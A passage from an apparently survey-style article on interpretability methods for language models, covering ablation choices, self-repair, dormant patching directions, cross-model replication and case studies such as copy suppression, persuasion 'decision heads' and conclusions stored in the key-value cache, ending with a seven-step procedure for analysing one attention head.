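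Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found effects of this kind in larger models. In OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, removing five heads that attended to the repeated name in the two-name task raised accuracy by 0.6 points, but the right name's average lead over the wrong one fell from 3.95 to 0.95. In OLMo 1B, removing five heads lowered accuracy on a task about later years by only 0.6 points, while the correct years' lead fell by almost 2.

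The right name's lead over the wrong one can also mislead. OLMoE ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.6% of sentences, but its accuracy was only 58.6% because function words and punctuation often outranked both names. An ablation could change how readily the model predicts any name without changing the lead, so it is safer to report both the lead and accuracy.

### Real effects that are not specific

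Among 144 heads, some five will always have the largest effects, even if the differences are mostly noise. Huang therefore chose the five heads using half of the examples and measured their effects on the other half. Removing one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the chosen five.

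This is good evidence of a real effect on the copying task, but the heads might be important for almost any text. To test this, Huang subtracted the heads' average effect on the addition problems from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so their effect on addition must have been about 0.273 nats, roughly two-thirds of their effect on copying. About 8% of random sets had a difference at least this large (p = 0.078). When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task instead of 200, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

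In DistilGPT2, the heads passed the same test (0.492 against 0.023 for random heads, p = 0.001). Addition is an awkward comparison, though, because GPT-2 small can't add. A second task that the model performs well would show more clearly whether the heads help specifically with copying.

The specificity may be weak partly because four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage can affect all later layers. In OLMo, Xu found that removing five layer-0 heads selected for a task about number and date sequences lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, but removing five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average. A control drawn from the whole network would have made the selected heads seem far more specific to the task.

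Heads in later layers can also serve many tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belong to the circuits for all six tasks in the paper. The one in layer 15 gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in the two-name task. A researcher who ablated it only on the two-name task could conclude that it specialises in names.

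### When the replacement does the damage

Zero can be far outside the range of values that an activation normally takes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to calculate how far a replacement moves a neuron. They use pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false. If the neuron's activation is a on the statement under test and a′ on its partner, replacing it with v gives a dose of

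λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), with m = (a + a′) / 2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the activation to zero on a false statement gives a dose of 2, which means the neuron indicates "false" twice as strongly as before. On a true statement, zero gives a dose of −2, so the neuron indicates "false" there too, and just as strongly. Setting the activation to 2 would instead have removed the difference between true and false statements. Using the neuron's average activation over a general collection of texts might give yet another dose.

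He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, compared zero, mean and resample ablation in small language models made of separate modules. These modules can exchange information only through a shared channel. To answer "Where is the football?", one module has to supply who holds it, and another has to know where that person is. He and Wu asked each of four models 512 such questions and then ablated the channel:

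| Model | Correct normally | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 332 | 117 | 115 | 114 |
| A2 | 332 | 120 | 120 | 108 |
| B1 | 360 | 129 | 131 | 120 |
| B2 | 404 | 140 | 118 | 114 |

All three replacements led to the same conclusion here, but they differed more on questions that a single module could answer. Zero and mean ablation changed the number of correct answers only slightly (from 14 fewer to 17 more), while resampling reduced it by 8 to 76. Resampling uses a message from another input, so it removes information and also adds information that is wrong for the current question.

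The choice between zeroing and resampling mattered a great deal in two models with a second route between the modules. These models gave only 22 and 6 fewer correct answers out of 512 when the main channel was set to zero, but 96 and 84 fewer when it was resampled. During training, He and Wu had zeroed the channel on half of the examples, so the models had learned to cope with that ablation. Ordinary language models don't get such training, but the result shows that a harmless zero ablation doesn't prove that a model ignores a channel.

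An earlier proposal avoids choosing between the usual replacements. Optimal ablation, introduced by Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, sets the component to whichever constant does the least harm:

v* = the v that minimises E[loss when the component is fixed at v]

This loss can't be higher than the loss from zero or mean ablation on the same texts, since both also use a constant. It can't be higher than the average loss from random resampling either, because at least one of the resampled values must give a loss no higher than that average. The remaining loss comes from the component no longer varying with the input. Li and Janson report that their method finds smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods.

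The best constant can still contain information about the task. If nine out of ten prompts have the same answer, the optimisation may produce a vector that favours that answer. A researcher should therefore choose the constant on one set of prompts and test it on another with a different mix of answers.

### Self-repair

The backup heads that take over from the name movers in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablated one. The measured effect of the ablation is then smaller than the ablated component's contribution.

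In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to separate self-repair from erasure. A first component produces x, which normally equals the input u, and a later one adds f to it:

y = x + f(x, u)

With erasure, f is always −x, so y is zero with or without x. With self-repair, f is zero in a normal run but becomes u when x is missing, so y always equals u. Ablating x has no effect on y in either case, but in the normal run x reaches the output only with self-repair. Looking at the later component before and after the ablation shows which is happening.

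Layer normalisation also compensates for the removal of a head. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 10 before the unembedding, and one head contributes a vector of length 6 that is perpendicular to the rest. Removing it leaves a length of 8. If the correct token leads its rival by 5 points, and the head supplies 2 of them, the other components supply 3. Without the head, layer normalisation divides their output by a number 20% smaller, so their 3 points become 3.75. The lead therefore falls by 1.25 points instead of 2, even though no later head or MLP has changed its output.

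In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to normalisation. They also found late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. The models they studied, and those McGrath and colleagues studied, are now obsolete.

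Ahmad and colleagues have since argued that much of what looks like self-repair is present before the ablation. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, just one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. The researchers changed these core neurons by different doses and measured what later components contributed to the margin. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution of a component r roughly followed a straight line:

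contribution of r = own + γ λ

Here "own" is what the component contributes independently of the core neurons. If γ is negative, the component opposes the core neurons and is called a counterweight. In Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight in layer 38 lowered the margin by 2.1 nats in a normal run. After the researchers weakened the core signal and then reversed it far beyond its natural range, the same neuron raised the margin by 3.9 nats.

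The straight lines fit better with components that respond in proportion all the time than with backup components that switch on only after a loss, whose response would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components the researchers checked.

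γ tended to be larger when a core neuron's output weights overlapped more with a later component's input weights (rank correlation 0.73), but the overlap didn't predict γ's sign. The overlap predicted the component's contribution in a normal run about equally well, so it may measure general importance as much as compensation.

If this account is right, a small ablation effect can accurately reflect a small net effect. But, as with units C1 and C2, this doesn't mean the ablated component's output went unused, because the counterweight still reads it.

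The study covers one kind of judgement, and Ahmad and colleagues selected the components because they write words related to truth or falsity. They also tested the two-name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line and three did not. All seven acted as counterweights, but other tasks may involve backups that do switch on.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one. As it removed more of them, backup heads responded more strongly, and heads that normally suppress the predicted token suppressed it less. But when it subtracted the retrieval heads' output only from the direct inputs of selected later heads, the backup heads hardly responded. Their response to the full ablation must therefore depend partly on other routes, so path patching one direct connection could miss it.

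One way to measure self-repair is to subtract the head's output while holding the outputs of all later components at their original values, so that none can respond. The difference between this result and that of an ordinary ablation is the repair. Removing several groups of heads together can also expose compensation. In Pythia 1B, Xu found that removing the heads that looked like name movers raised accuracy on the two-name task by 7 points, which on its own would have suggested that those heads were useless or harmful. Removing the heads that looked like S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 33 points, and removing both groups lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name on average.

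### Patching a direction that the model does not use

Replacing only one direction of an activation can create an effect that doesn't occur in normal runs, even though it seems more precise than replacing the whole activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units. The first carries the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero. The third alone carries the input to the output.

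Suppose the three units are (1, 0, 1) when the input is 1 and (5, 0, 5) when it is 5, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals the input. A patch then replaces the first run's component along the direction halfway between the first two units with the second run's component. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. This matches the second run's output exactly, but only because the patch activated the second unit, which is zero in every normal run. Makelov and colleagues call such a route a dormant pathway.

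They suggest splitting the direction into the part that later layers respond to and the part they ignore, and patching only the first part. In the example, this means patching the second unit alone. That unit is zero in both runs, so patching it changes nothing and the apparent effect disappears. A researcher can also check how much each part normally varies from text to text.

Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation of the published cases in a 2024 reply (noted in Tanyel and Ayvaz's 2026 review, *Whose Effect Is It?*). Real networks rarely have units that are completely disconnected or completely dormant, so researchers can still disagree about how to apply the toy network's distinction to them.

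Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a test that doesn't depend on settling this. Let Δ be the difference between the activations in the two runs, and let w be the gradient of the score being measured. For small changes, patching along a unit vector d has an effect of about

(wᵀ d)(dᵀ Δ)

These effects add up to wᵀ Δ, the effect of patching the whole activation, when summed over a full set of perpendicular directions. A single direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the remaining directions has the opposite sign. In the three-unit network, the direction halfway between the first two units changes the output by 4, the perpendicular direction in the same plane changes it by −4, and the third unit changes it by 4, so patching the whole activation changes it by 4.

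For one pair of texts, the direction with the largest effect lies halfway between w and Δ. If the cosine between w and Δ is 0.2, patching only this direction has three times the effect of patching everything. Training a direction to maximize the effect will tend to find this one, whether or not it isolates the property of interest.

This happens with distributed alignment search, a method that learns which direction to replace so that the model gives the other text's answer. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the learned direction just before the unembedding changed the final score 3.0 times as much as replacing the whole activation there. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the effect of switching the whole input, most of the excess effect disappeared. They also found excess effects inside the networks,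 sometimes at places where replacing the whole activation had no significant effect.

The practical remedy is to patch the whole activation at the same place and report both results. If patching a learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, the direction could still represent the property, but the larger effect is not evidence that it does.

### The same task in other models

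Even a well-controlled result may apply to only one model. Xu tested this with Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about a billion parameters per token. The four tasks were to choose the unrepeated name, complete a range of years with a later year, continue a sequence such as days or months, and recall which of two people lives in which city.

For each task, Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers. The table shows which kind of head lowered accuracy most when removed, and by how many percentage points. For later years in OLMo, no ablation had much effect on accuracy.

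| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated name | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name mover, −18 |
| Later year | Attends to first year, −69 | Attends to first year, −1 | Previous-token, −6 |
| Next in sequence | Selected for attention to current item, −38 | Attends to current item, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Person's city | Mostly induction, −16 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

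The procedure could be used in every model, but the important heads differed between models. Removing previous-token heads almost destroyed Pythia's ability to choose the right name, but raised accuracy by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. A researcher who assumed that all three models used GPT-2 small's circuit would have misidentified the most important heads in Pythia.

Xu slightly overstates the variation in concluding that no two of the 12 results share the same main kind of head with a similar effect, since previous-token heads have similar effects on the city task in OLMo and OLMoE. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of sentences, while Wang and colleagues earlier found 99.3%. This unexplained difference may come from the prompts, and it is a reason to repeat the comparison before relying on the exact figures. Xu tested only one trained copy of each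 model, so some of the variation might also appear between two training runs of the same design.

Judging heads by their attention pattern could even lead to the opposite of the right conclusion. On the city task, removing the five heads that Xu first selected in Pythia raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%. Four of these heads attended mainly to the first token. Xu thinks they were adding a signal that competed with the answer. Excluding heads that attend mainly to the first token led to the useful set in the table, but the same filter in OLMo excluded the heads that mattered.

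Xu therefore recommends also removing each selected head separately. In OLMo, three of the five selected heads helped with the city task, one made it harder and one had almost no effect. Separate removals reveal mixed effects that a group ablation hides, but those effects needn't sum to the group's effect. In Pythia, removing any one of the five heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. Those gains would add up to at least 65 points, but removing all five heads together raised accuracy by 37.

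*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between attention and effect in a model that makes predictions from tables of numbers. Two heads in the model's first layer concentrated their attention equally strongly, but only one had a sizeable effect when removed.

### Readings that remain open

A positive result does not show what the later components did with the information. He and Wu trained two models that a standard experiment could not distinguish. The models answered 512 and 510 of 512 questions correctly, but only 90 and 119 with the channel switched off. Copying in a message from another input made both models give that input's answer every time.

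But the sending module might have worked out the whole answer, and the receiver might only have passed it on. To test this, He and Wu chose inputs for which each possibility predicted a different answer. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. A receiver that ignores the message from the other input should output "room", one that passes on a finished answer should output "kitchen", and one that looks up Bill in its own memory should output "hospital". One model passed on the other input's answer in all 512 cases, and the second combined the message with its own memory in all 512.

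If ablating a value has no measurable effect, the model may not use the value on the texts tested, another route may supply the same information, or the effects may cancel. He and Wu tested for a second route in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first named a person and later had to find that person's code in a table. When the researchers replaced the name's keys and values in every layer with averages, the number of correct answers fell only from 100 to 69 out of 128. But when they copied in the layer 4 residual stream at the name from another conversation, the number of answers giving the new name's code rose from 12 to 71. The model was using the name, even though it could often answer without those cached keys and values.

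In another of their models, a single module could read all the facts, and the evidence that the messages between modules went unused was much stronger. Setting the messages to zero changed none of 2,048 answers, and neither did replacing them with messages from a question that had a different answer. The module could answer the questions from its own memory, so it didn't need the messages. Even this result applies only to the kinds of question that He and Wu asked.

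## Case studies that combine weights, activations and ablation

Weights can suggest which later head uses an earlier head's output, and interventions can test this. Several studies have examined the same heads with more than one kind of evidence. In some, the results from weights and interventions agree closely, while in others they agree only about which layers matter.

### A channel hidden inside a head

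Wang and colleagues showed by path patching that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small change the name movers' queries. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that pairs of heads that interact in the two-name task, including these, did not reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs. A score for a whole head can therefore miss a connection between heads.

Merullo and colleagues suspected that the heads communicate through only one or two directions. To look for them, they used the singular value decomposition to split each head's OV matrix into 64 pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another with strength σ_i. They then computed the composition score of each piece with the later head. The whole head's score is related to these by

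score(head)² = Σ_i (σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²) × score(piece i)²

so a single well-connected piece makes little difference to the total. Suppose all 64 pieces have equal strength, one of them scores 0.2 with a later head, and the other 63 score 0.036, as random directions would. The whole head then scores 0.044, which is hard to tell from chance.

One piece of head 8.6 had a score with name mover 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for the head's pieces. The other S-inhibition heads showed the same pattern. Duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the S-inhibition heads' values mainly through two of its pieces. But the method found no such outlier between a previous-token head and the keys of an induction head, so it would miss one of the best-established connections in the model.

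Next, they removed pieces from the weights by setting their singular values to zero. They measured the name mover's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the wrong one. Removing the best-connected piece from a single head generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, but removing it from head 7.3 alone had little effect. Such modest effects are to be expected when four heads do similar work.

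Another ablation kept only one piece in each S-inhibition head. Keeping the best-connected pieces reduced the difference in attention from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping each head's strongest piece reduced it to 0.04. The name mover therefore relied on a different direction from the one each head writes most strongly. But the best-connected pieces preserved less than half of the original difference, so the heads must also affect the name mover in other ways.

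Merullo and colleagues tested what the channel carries by replacing the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the one direction that its best-connected piece writes. Large multiples of one sign made the name mover avoid whichever name came first in the sentence, and multiples of the other sign made it avoid the second, regardless of what the names were. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that these heads pass on a name's position more than the name itself.

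To check for a dormant pathway, Merullo and colleagues copied the channel's contents between sentences that differed only slightly. This removed 97.5% of the right name's lead over the wrong one and changed the model's choice in 35% of cases. In earlier work, Makelov and colleagues had trained a direction specifically to change the answer. It removed 111.5% of the lead and changed the choice in 45.1% of cases. The channel's effect was fairly close to this, even though Merullo and colleagues had found the channel in the weights, without training it to have a large effect. This makes a dormant pathway less likely.

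### The channel and a list of items

The channel also helped explain a weakness of the model. Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts that list several things to buy and then repeat all but one in a different order. The model has to name the missing item. GPT-2 small got worse at this as the lists grew longer, and it tended to choose the last item whether or not that was the right answer.

The S-inhibition heads were active on these prompts, attending to the items that had appeared twice. With more than two items, changing one piece could direct the name mover only to the first or last item. Changing three pieces together could direct it to any item in a short list. Each item had its own region in this three-dimensional space, but the regions shrank as the researchers added items and began to break up at around nine or ten items. Merullo and colleagues concluded that the channel has limited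 capacity.

They then set the three pieces to the region for the right answer. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on lists of three items and reached about 51% on lists of eight, roughly what the unmodified model achieved on lists of four. The experimenters used the correct item's position to choose the region, so this method can't improve the model's accuracy on unseen lists. The results show that the model can find an item when the channel points to it, and that part of the difficulty is setting the channel correctly.

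Among the heads Merullo and colleagues examined, the strongest connection in the weights to name mover 9.9's attention came from a piece of head 8.3. Yet removing that piece changed the attention difference in the two-name task by less than 0.01. On ordinary text, head 8.3 seemed to attend to plausible continuations, such as "pork" after "eating" but not after "drinking". But when the researchers added a large multiple of its output direction to the residual stream, the name mover's attention to such words rose only slightly on average, and the results varied a lot from text to text. The connection may have a function that nobody has identified, or it may be mostly interference.

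This method is also harder to apply to current models. Most of them encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so there is no single QK matrix to decompose. Merullo and colleagues suggest using the query and key matrices separately, but they did not test this.

### Keeping only the proposed mechanism

Merullo and colleagues mostly removed a proposed mechanism and measured what was lost. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), another study of GPT-2 small, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues instead kept a proposed mechanism and removed everything else the head did. They examined head 10.7, one of the two heads that lowered the right name's score in the two-name task.

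The hypothesis came largely from the weights. For most tokens, the head's OV matrix produces a vector that lowers that token's score. Its QK matrix produces strong attention when the query contains the direction for predicting a token and the key comes from an earlier occurrence of that token. Together these suggest that when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and makes the prediction less confident.

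To test this on ordinary text, they kept the head's output only from source tokens that the model was already predicting strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own scores. They replaced the rest with averages. They then compared the change in the model's predictions with the change from averaging the whole head:

share retained = 1 − (change with only the mechanism left) / (change with the whole head averaged)

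Copy suppression explained 76.9% of head 10.7's effect. This is stronger evidence about the head's role than a test on one task, because it covers the kind of text the model was trained on. The remaining 23.1% might come from other functions or from a slightly too narrow definition of the mechanism. Copy suppression also explains some self-repair, because head 10.7 has less to suppress when a head that copies a word is ablated.

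### Persuasion and the heads that choose an option

Newer studies use larger models and tend to intervene first. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until it reads a passage arguing for a wrong option. They tested Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B. For the patching experiments, they kept only cases where the passage changed the answer, so those results describe successful persuasion.

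Sun and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from a run in which a neutral sentence replaced the persuasive passage. In each model, one or a few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. In Llama-3 it was mainly head 24 in layer 17. Replacing this head's output raised the probability of the right option by 47 percentage points on average. Replacing only its attention weights, while keeping the values from the persuasive run, raised it by 42. So the passage works mainly by changing which option the head attends to, and hardly at all by changing the values there. Sun and colleagues call such heads "decision heads" because each copies whichever option it attends to.

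To find what controls this attention, Sun and colleagues approximated the head's attention score as a product of three numbers:

score(t, s) ≈ (u_qᵀ x_t) × (u_qᵀ W_QK u_k) × (u_kᵀ x_s)

Only the last number differs between the options, so the option whose residual stream points furthest along u_k should receive the most attention. Changing the decision heads' keys along this direction made the models choose the targeted option more often. Changing the keys along random directions had almost no effect, and neither did making the same change to the values.

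An earlier component must therefore write along u_k at the option tokens. To find it, Sun and colleagues replaced the name of the wrong answer in the passage with a vague phrase, such as "a person" for "Christopher Columbus", and kept the edited passages for which the model answered correctly again. They swapped the attention outputs at the option tokens between the original and edited passages, one layer at a time. The largest effects generally came from layers several steps before the decision heads, while the layers immediately before those heads had much smaller effects.

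At this point they turned to the weights. The layers in between can transform what an earlier head writes, so they first estimated how a small change in that head's output alters the decision head's input at the same token. They averaged this over 7,813 positions in Wikipedia text to get a matrix A, and computed

score = ‖u_kᵀ A W_OV‖ / ‖A W_OV‖

This is a composition score between the earlier head's OV matrix and the single direction that the decision head reads. High scores were also concentrated in the earlier layers, and scores were lower just before the decision heads.

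The two kinds of evidence agree here only about broad regions of layers. The heads with the highest scores may not be the ones with the largest effects, so a head-by-head comparison would be a stricter test. The score also depends on activations as well as weights, because Sun and colleagues estimated A from activations and fitted u_k to attention scores on the task.

Their interventions give better evidence that the earlier layers affect the answer through the decision heads. When the researchers patched an earlier layer but held the decision heads' attention at its original values, much of the change in the answer disappeared. When they copied only the altered attention into an otherwise unmodified run, much of the change reappeared.

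They also selected eight earlier heads in each model that attended to the passage and affected the answer, and patched all eight together. The table shows how much of the difference in the right option's probability patching them accounted for.

| Model | Persuasive outputs put into the vague version | Vague outputs put into the persuasive version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 72% | 46% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12% | 63% |
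| OLMo-2 7B | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 26% |

In Gemma, these heads contributed a lot to persuasion but were far from enough to produce it on their own. A researcher who ran only the first experiment would have thought they were unimportant.

Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to the decision heads' key matrices. It raised accuracy on held-out persuasive questions by 12 to 41 percentage points and preserved more than 95% of the models' answers to the neutral versions. The same kind of correction to random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This is good evidence that these particular heads matter, but only for multiple-choice questions.

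### Conclusions stored in the cache

A model's answer can depend on a fact in the prompt even when the model does not return to the values stored at that fact. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gave models prompts containing a changeable detail and a rule about it, such as a user whose role is "verified admin" and a rule to refuse refunds to suspended users. Li then swapped parts of the key-value cache between prompts with different roles.

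Replacing only the entries at the role had almost no effect. On a scale where 0 means the model acts on the old role and 1 means it acts fully on the new one, Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.028. Recomputing all the entries after the role gave a score of 1. Li argues that the model works out what to do as it reads the prompt and stores its conclusions, which Li calls notes, at later tokens such as punctuation and the final instructions.

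The later entries might instead contain a copy of the role. To test this, Li kept the role fixed and changed one word in the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Replacing the entries at the changed word had no effect, while replacing the later entries reversed the model's decision completely. The complete reversal is unsurprising, because that replacement made the cache almost identical to the other prompt's. It is more informative that replacing the changed word's own entries had no effect. But this experiment can't distinguish a stored conclusion from a stored copy of the changed word.

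A linear probe didn't distinguish between these explanations either, because it could decode both the role and the decision at the same later token. In three models from the Qwen and Llama families, exchanging the eight most important later positions carried over 74–79% of the decision, while exchanging eight random ones carried over at most 3.5%. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, eight random later positions carried over about half, so the information seems less concentrated in those models.

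Li also looked for the heads that write and read the notes. At the last token, copying the outputs of 12 heads recovered between 0.72 and 0.82 of the decision in four models, while copying those of 12 random heads recovered almost nothing. Copying the outputs of the heads that write the notes recovered only 0.08 to 0.28. Li describes this as diffuse writing and concentrated reading. However, the comparison is uneven because Li's patching covered the single token where reading happens but only one of the many tokens where writing happens. A few heads might still do most of the writing across all those tokens.

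The notes are also redundant. Li trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama's residual stream and found latents that distinguished the two decisions perfectly. Changing the best latent recovered almost none of the decision, while changing the top 3 together recovered 0.30 and the top 30 recovered 0.54. Judging the best latent by how well it predicts the decision would greatly overestimate its importance.

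In a final test, Li replaced cache entries with entries from other prompts that led to the same or the opposite decision. Li measured how far this moved the decision, where 1 is a complete reversal.

| Model | All later entries, same decision | Notes only, opposite decision | Other later entries, opposite decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
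| Gemma-2-9B | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

The first column supports the idea that the later entries hold a conclusion, because entries from a different prompt worked just as well if they led to the same decision. The notes clearly matter most, but Li's claim that they alone govern the decision is too strong, since the other entries account for a fifth to a third of it.

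The experiments on heads used only 12 prompts per model. Li did not compare the weights of the writing and reading heads, so it is unclear which directions connect them. Exchanging cache entries replaces both the keys and the values, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the values.

The model sometimes uses the role's own entries. Replacing them was enough to produce the right decision every time when Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before it answered, but never when it didn't. For questions that asked the model to more or less repeat the detail, these entries accounted for 25–63% of the answer. The result of ablating the role's values would therefore depend on the question and on whether the model reasons in writing first.

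### From causal subspaces back to heads

Prakash and colleagues worked in the opposite order in their study of stories about characters and drinks, first intervening on the residual stream and then looking at the weights.

At the last token of the question, they found a reference to the drink's position in layers 34 to 52. After layer 56, the same kind of replacement made the model answer "tea", the drink from the other story, so the model had fetched the drink's name by then. To find which directions carried each piece of information, they computed the main directions along which the stream varies and trained a mask to select a few. They then replaced only the part of the stream along those directions. A mask trained this way can find directions with an artificial effect, but replacing the whole stream gave the same answers in the same layers, which makes that less of a concern.

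Prakash and colleagues then measured how much of each head's query matrix lay in the subspace for the position reference. The heads with the largest overlap were in later layers, where the interventions suggested that the model retrieves the drink. The value matrices that overlapped most with the subspace for the drink's name were also in later layers. As in the persuasion study, the weights and the interventions agree at the level of layers. The overlap measurements identify heads that could read the information, and ablating those heads would show whether they do.

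The interventions also show that changing one place at a time can miss a connection. Some of the stories say that one character can see what another is doing. The model appears to store a marker at that sentence and a matching marker at the question, and to compare the two. Between layers 24 and 31, changing the residual stream at both places together changed the answer, but changing it at only one did not, because the markers no longer matched.

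In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues altered the order references of the characters and containers at the tokens where the story mentions them. The model copies these references to both the drinks and the question, so both copies changed and still matched, and the answer stayed the same. When the researchers held the stream at the drinks fixed, the copies no longer matched as before, and the model gave the other drink.

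Similar steps appeared in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They also appeared in Llama-3-70B-Instruct on a different set of stories, in similar layers but in significantly different subspaces. A list of heads matched to the subspace for the first set of stories may therefore be wrong for the second, even if the model solves both in the same way.

### An order of work for one head

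These studies suggest investigating what later components do with a head's output by starting with the steps that take less work, since these narrow down what the more demanding steps have to test.

1. Decode the output. Find out what varies in it across a chosen set of texts, and use this to predict how the model's answer should change if the output did. If no decoder finds anything, the content may be nonlinear or spread over several heads, so the later steps should use the whole output instead of one direction. Success here only provides a hypothesis. Li's best latent predicted the decision perfectly and had no effect on it alone.

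2. List candidate readers from the weights. Score the head's directions separately, and include MLPs, the unembedding, and the keys and values through which the output can affect later tokens. If nothing stands out, the weights have failed to narrow the search, but this doesn't show that the output has no readers. The previous-token head and the induction head had no outlying direction, and they do interact. In that case, choose candidates from their activity on real text.

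3. Check what the candidates receive on real inputs. Calculate how much of each reader's input comes from the head, and compare this with matched texts in which the information is absent. If a reader receives almost nothing, its connection is probably irrelevant on those texts, though it may matter on others. If it receives the same amount on both sets, the head's contribution is more likely a constant than information about the task.

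4. Cut the specific path. Use path patching on one reader's query, key or value at a time. If removing the whole head changes the answer but no single path does, several readers may share the work, or the effect may pass through a component that the experiment held fixed. It is then worth cutting paths in groups. If neither has an effect, compensation or cancellation could be hiding it. And if two later components compare copies of the same information, as in the stories about drinks, one copy has to stay fixed while the other changes.

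5. Substitute a wrong value. Use an output from a text where the decoded information is different, and write down the expected answer beforehand. If the wrong value works as well as the right one, the reader needs some input there but not that information. If the answer changes to something unexpected, the hypothesis about the content is wrong or incomplete. Prakash and colleagues could tell a position from a drink's name because each predicted a different answer.

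6. Test for compensation. Repeat the ablation with later components held at their original outputs, and remove likely backup heads together with the head. If the effect grows, other components had been making up for the loss, and a small effect in step 4 doesn't mean that the output was unused. If there is still no effect through any path, that is fairly good evidence that the model doesn't use the output on these texts.

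7. Repeat the result on held-out inputs with matched controls. These should include random heads from the same layers, a direction fitted to scrambled labels, and a different task that the model does well. If the effect disappears on new examples of the same task, the original selection probably picked up noise. If the controls have effects of similar size, the intervention is disrupting the model in general. If the result holds on new examples but not on a different kind of text, the claim has to stay limited to the texts where it held.
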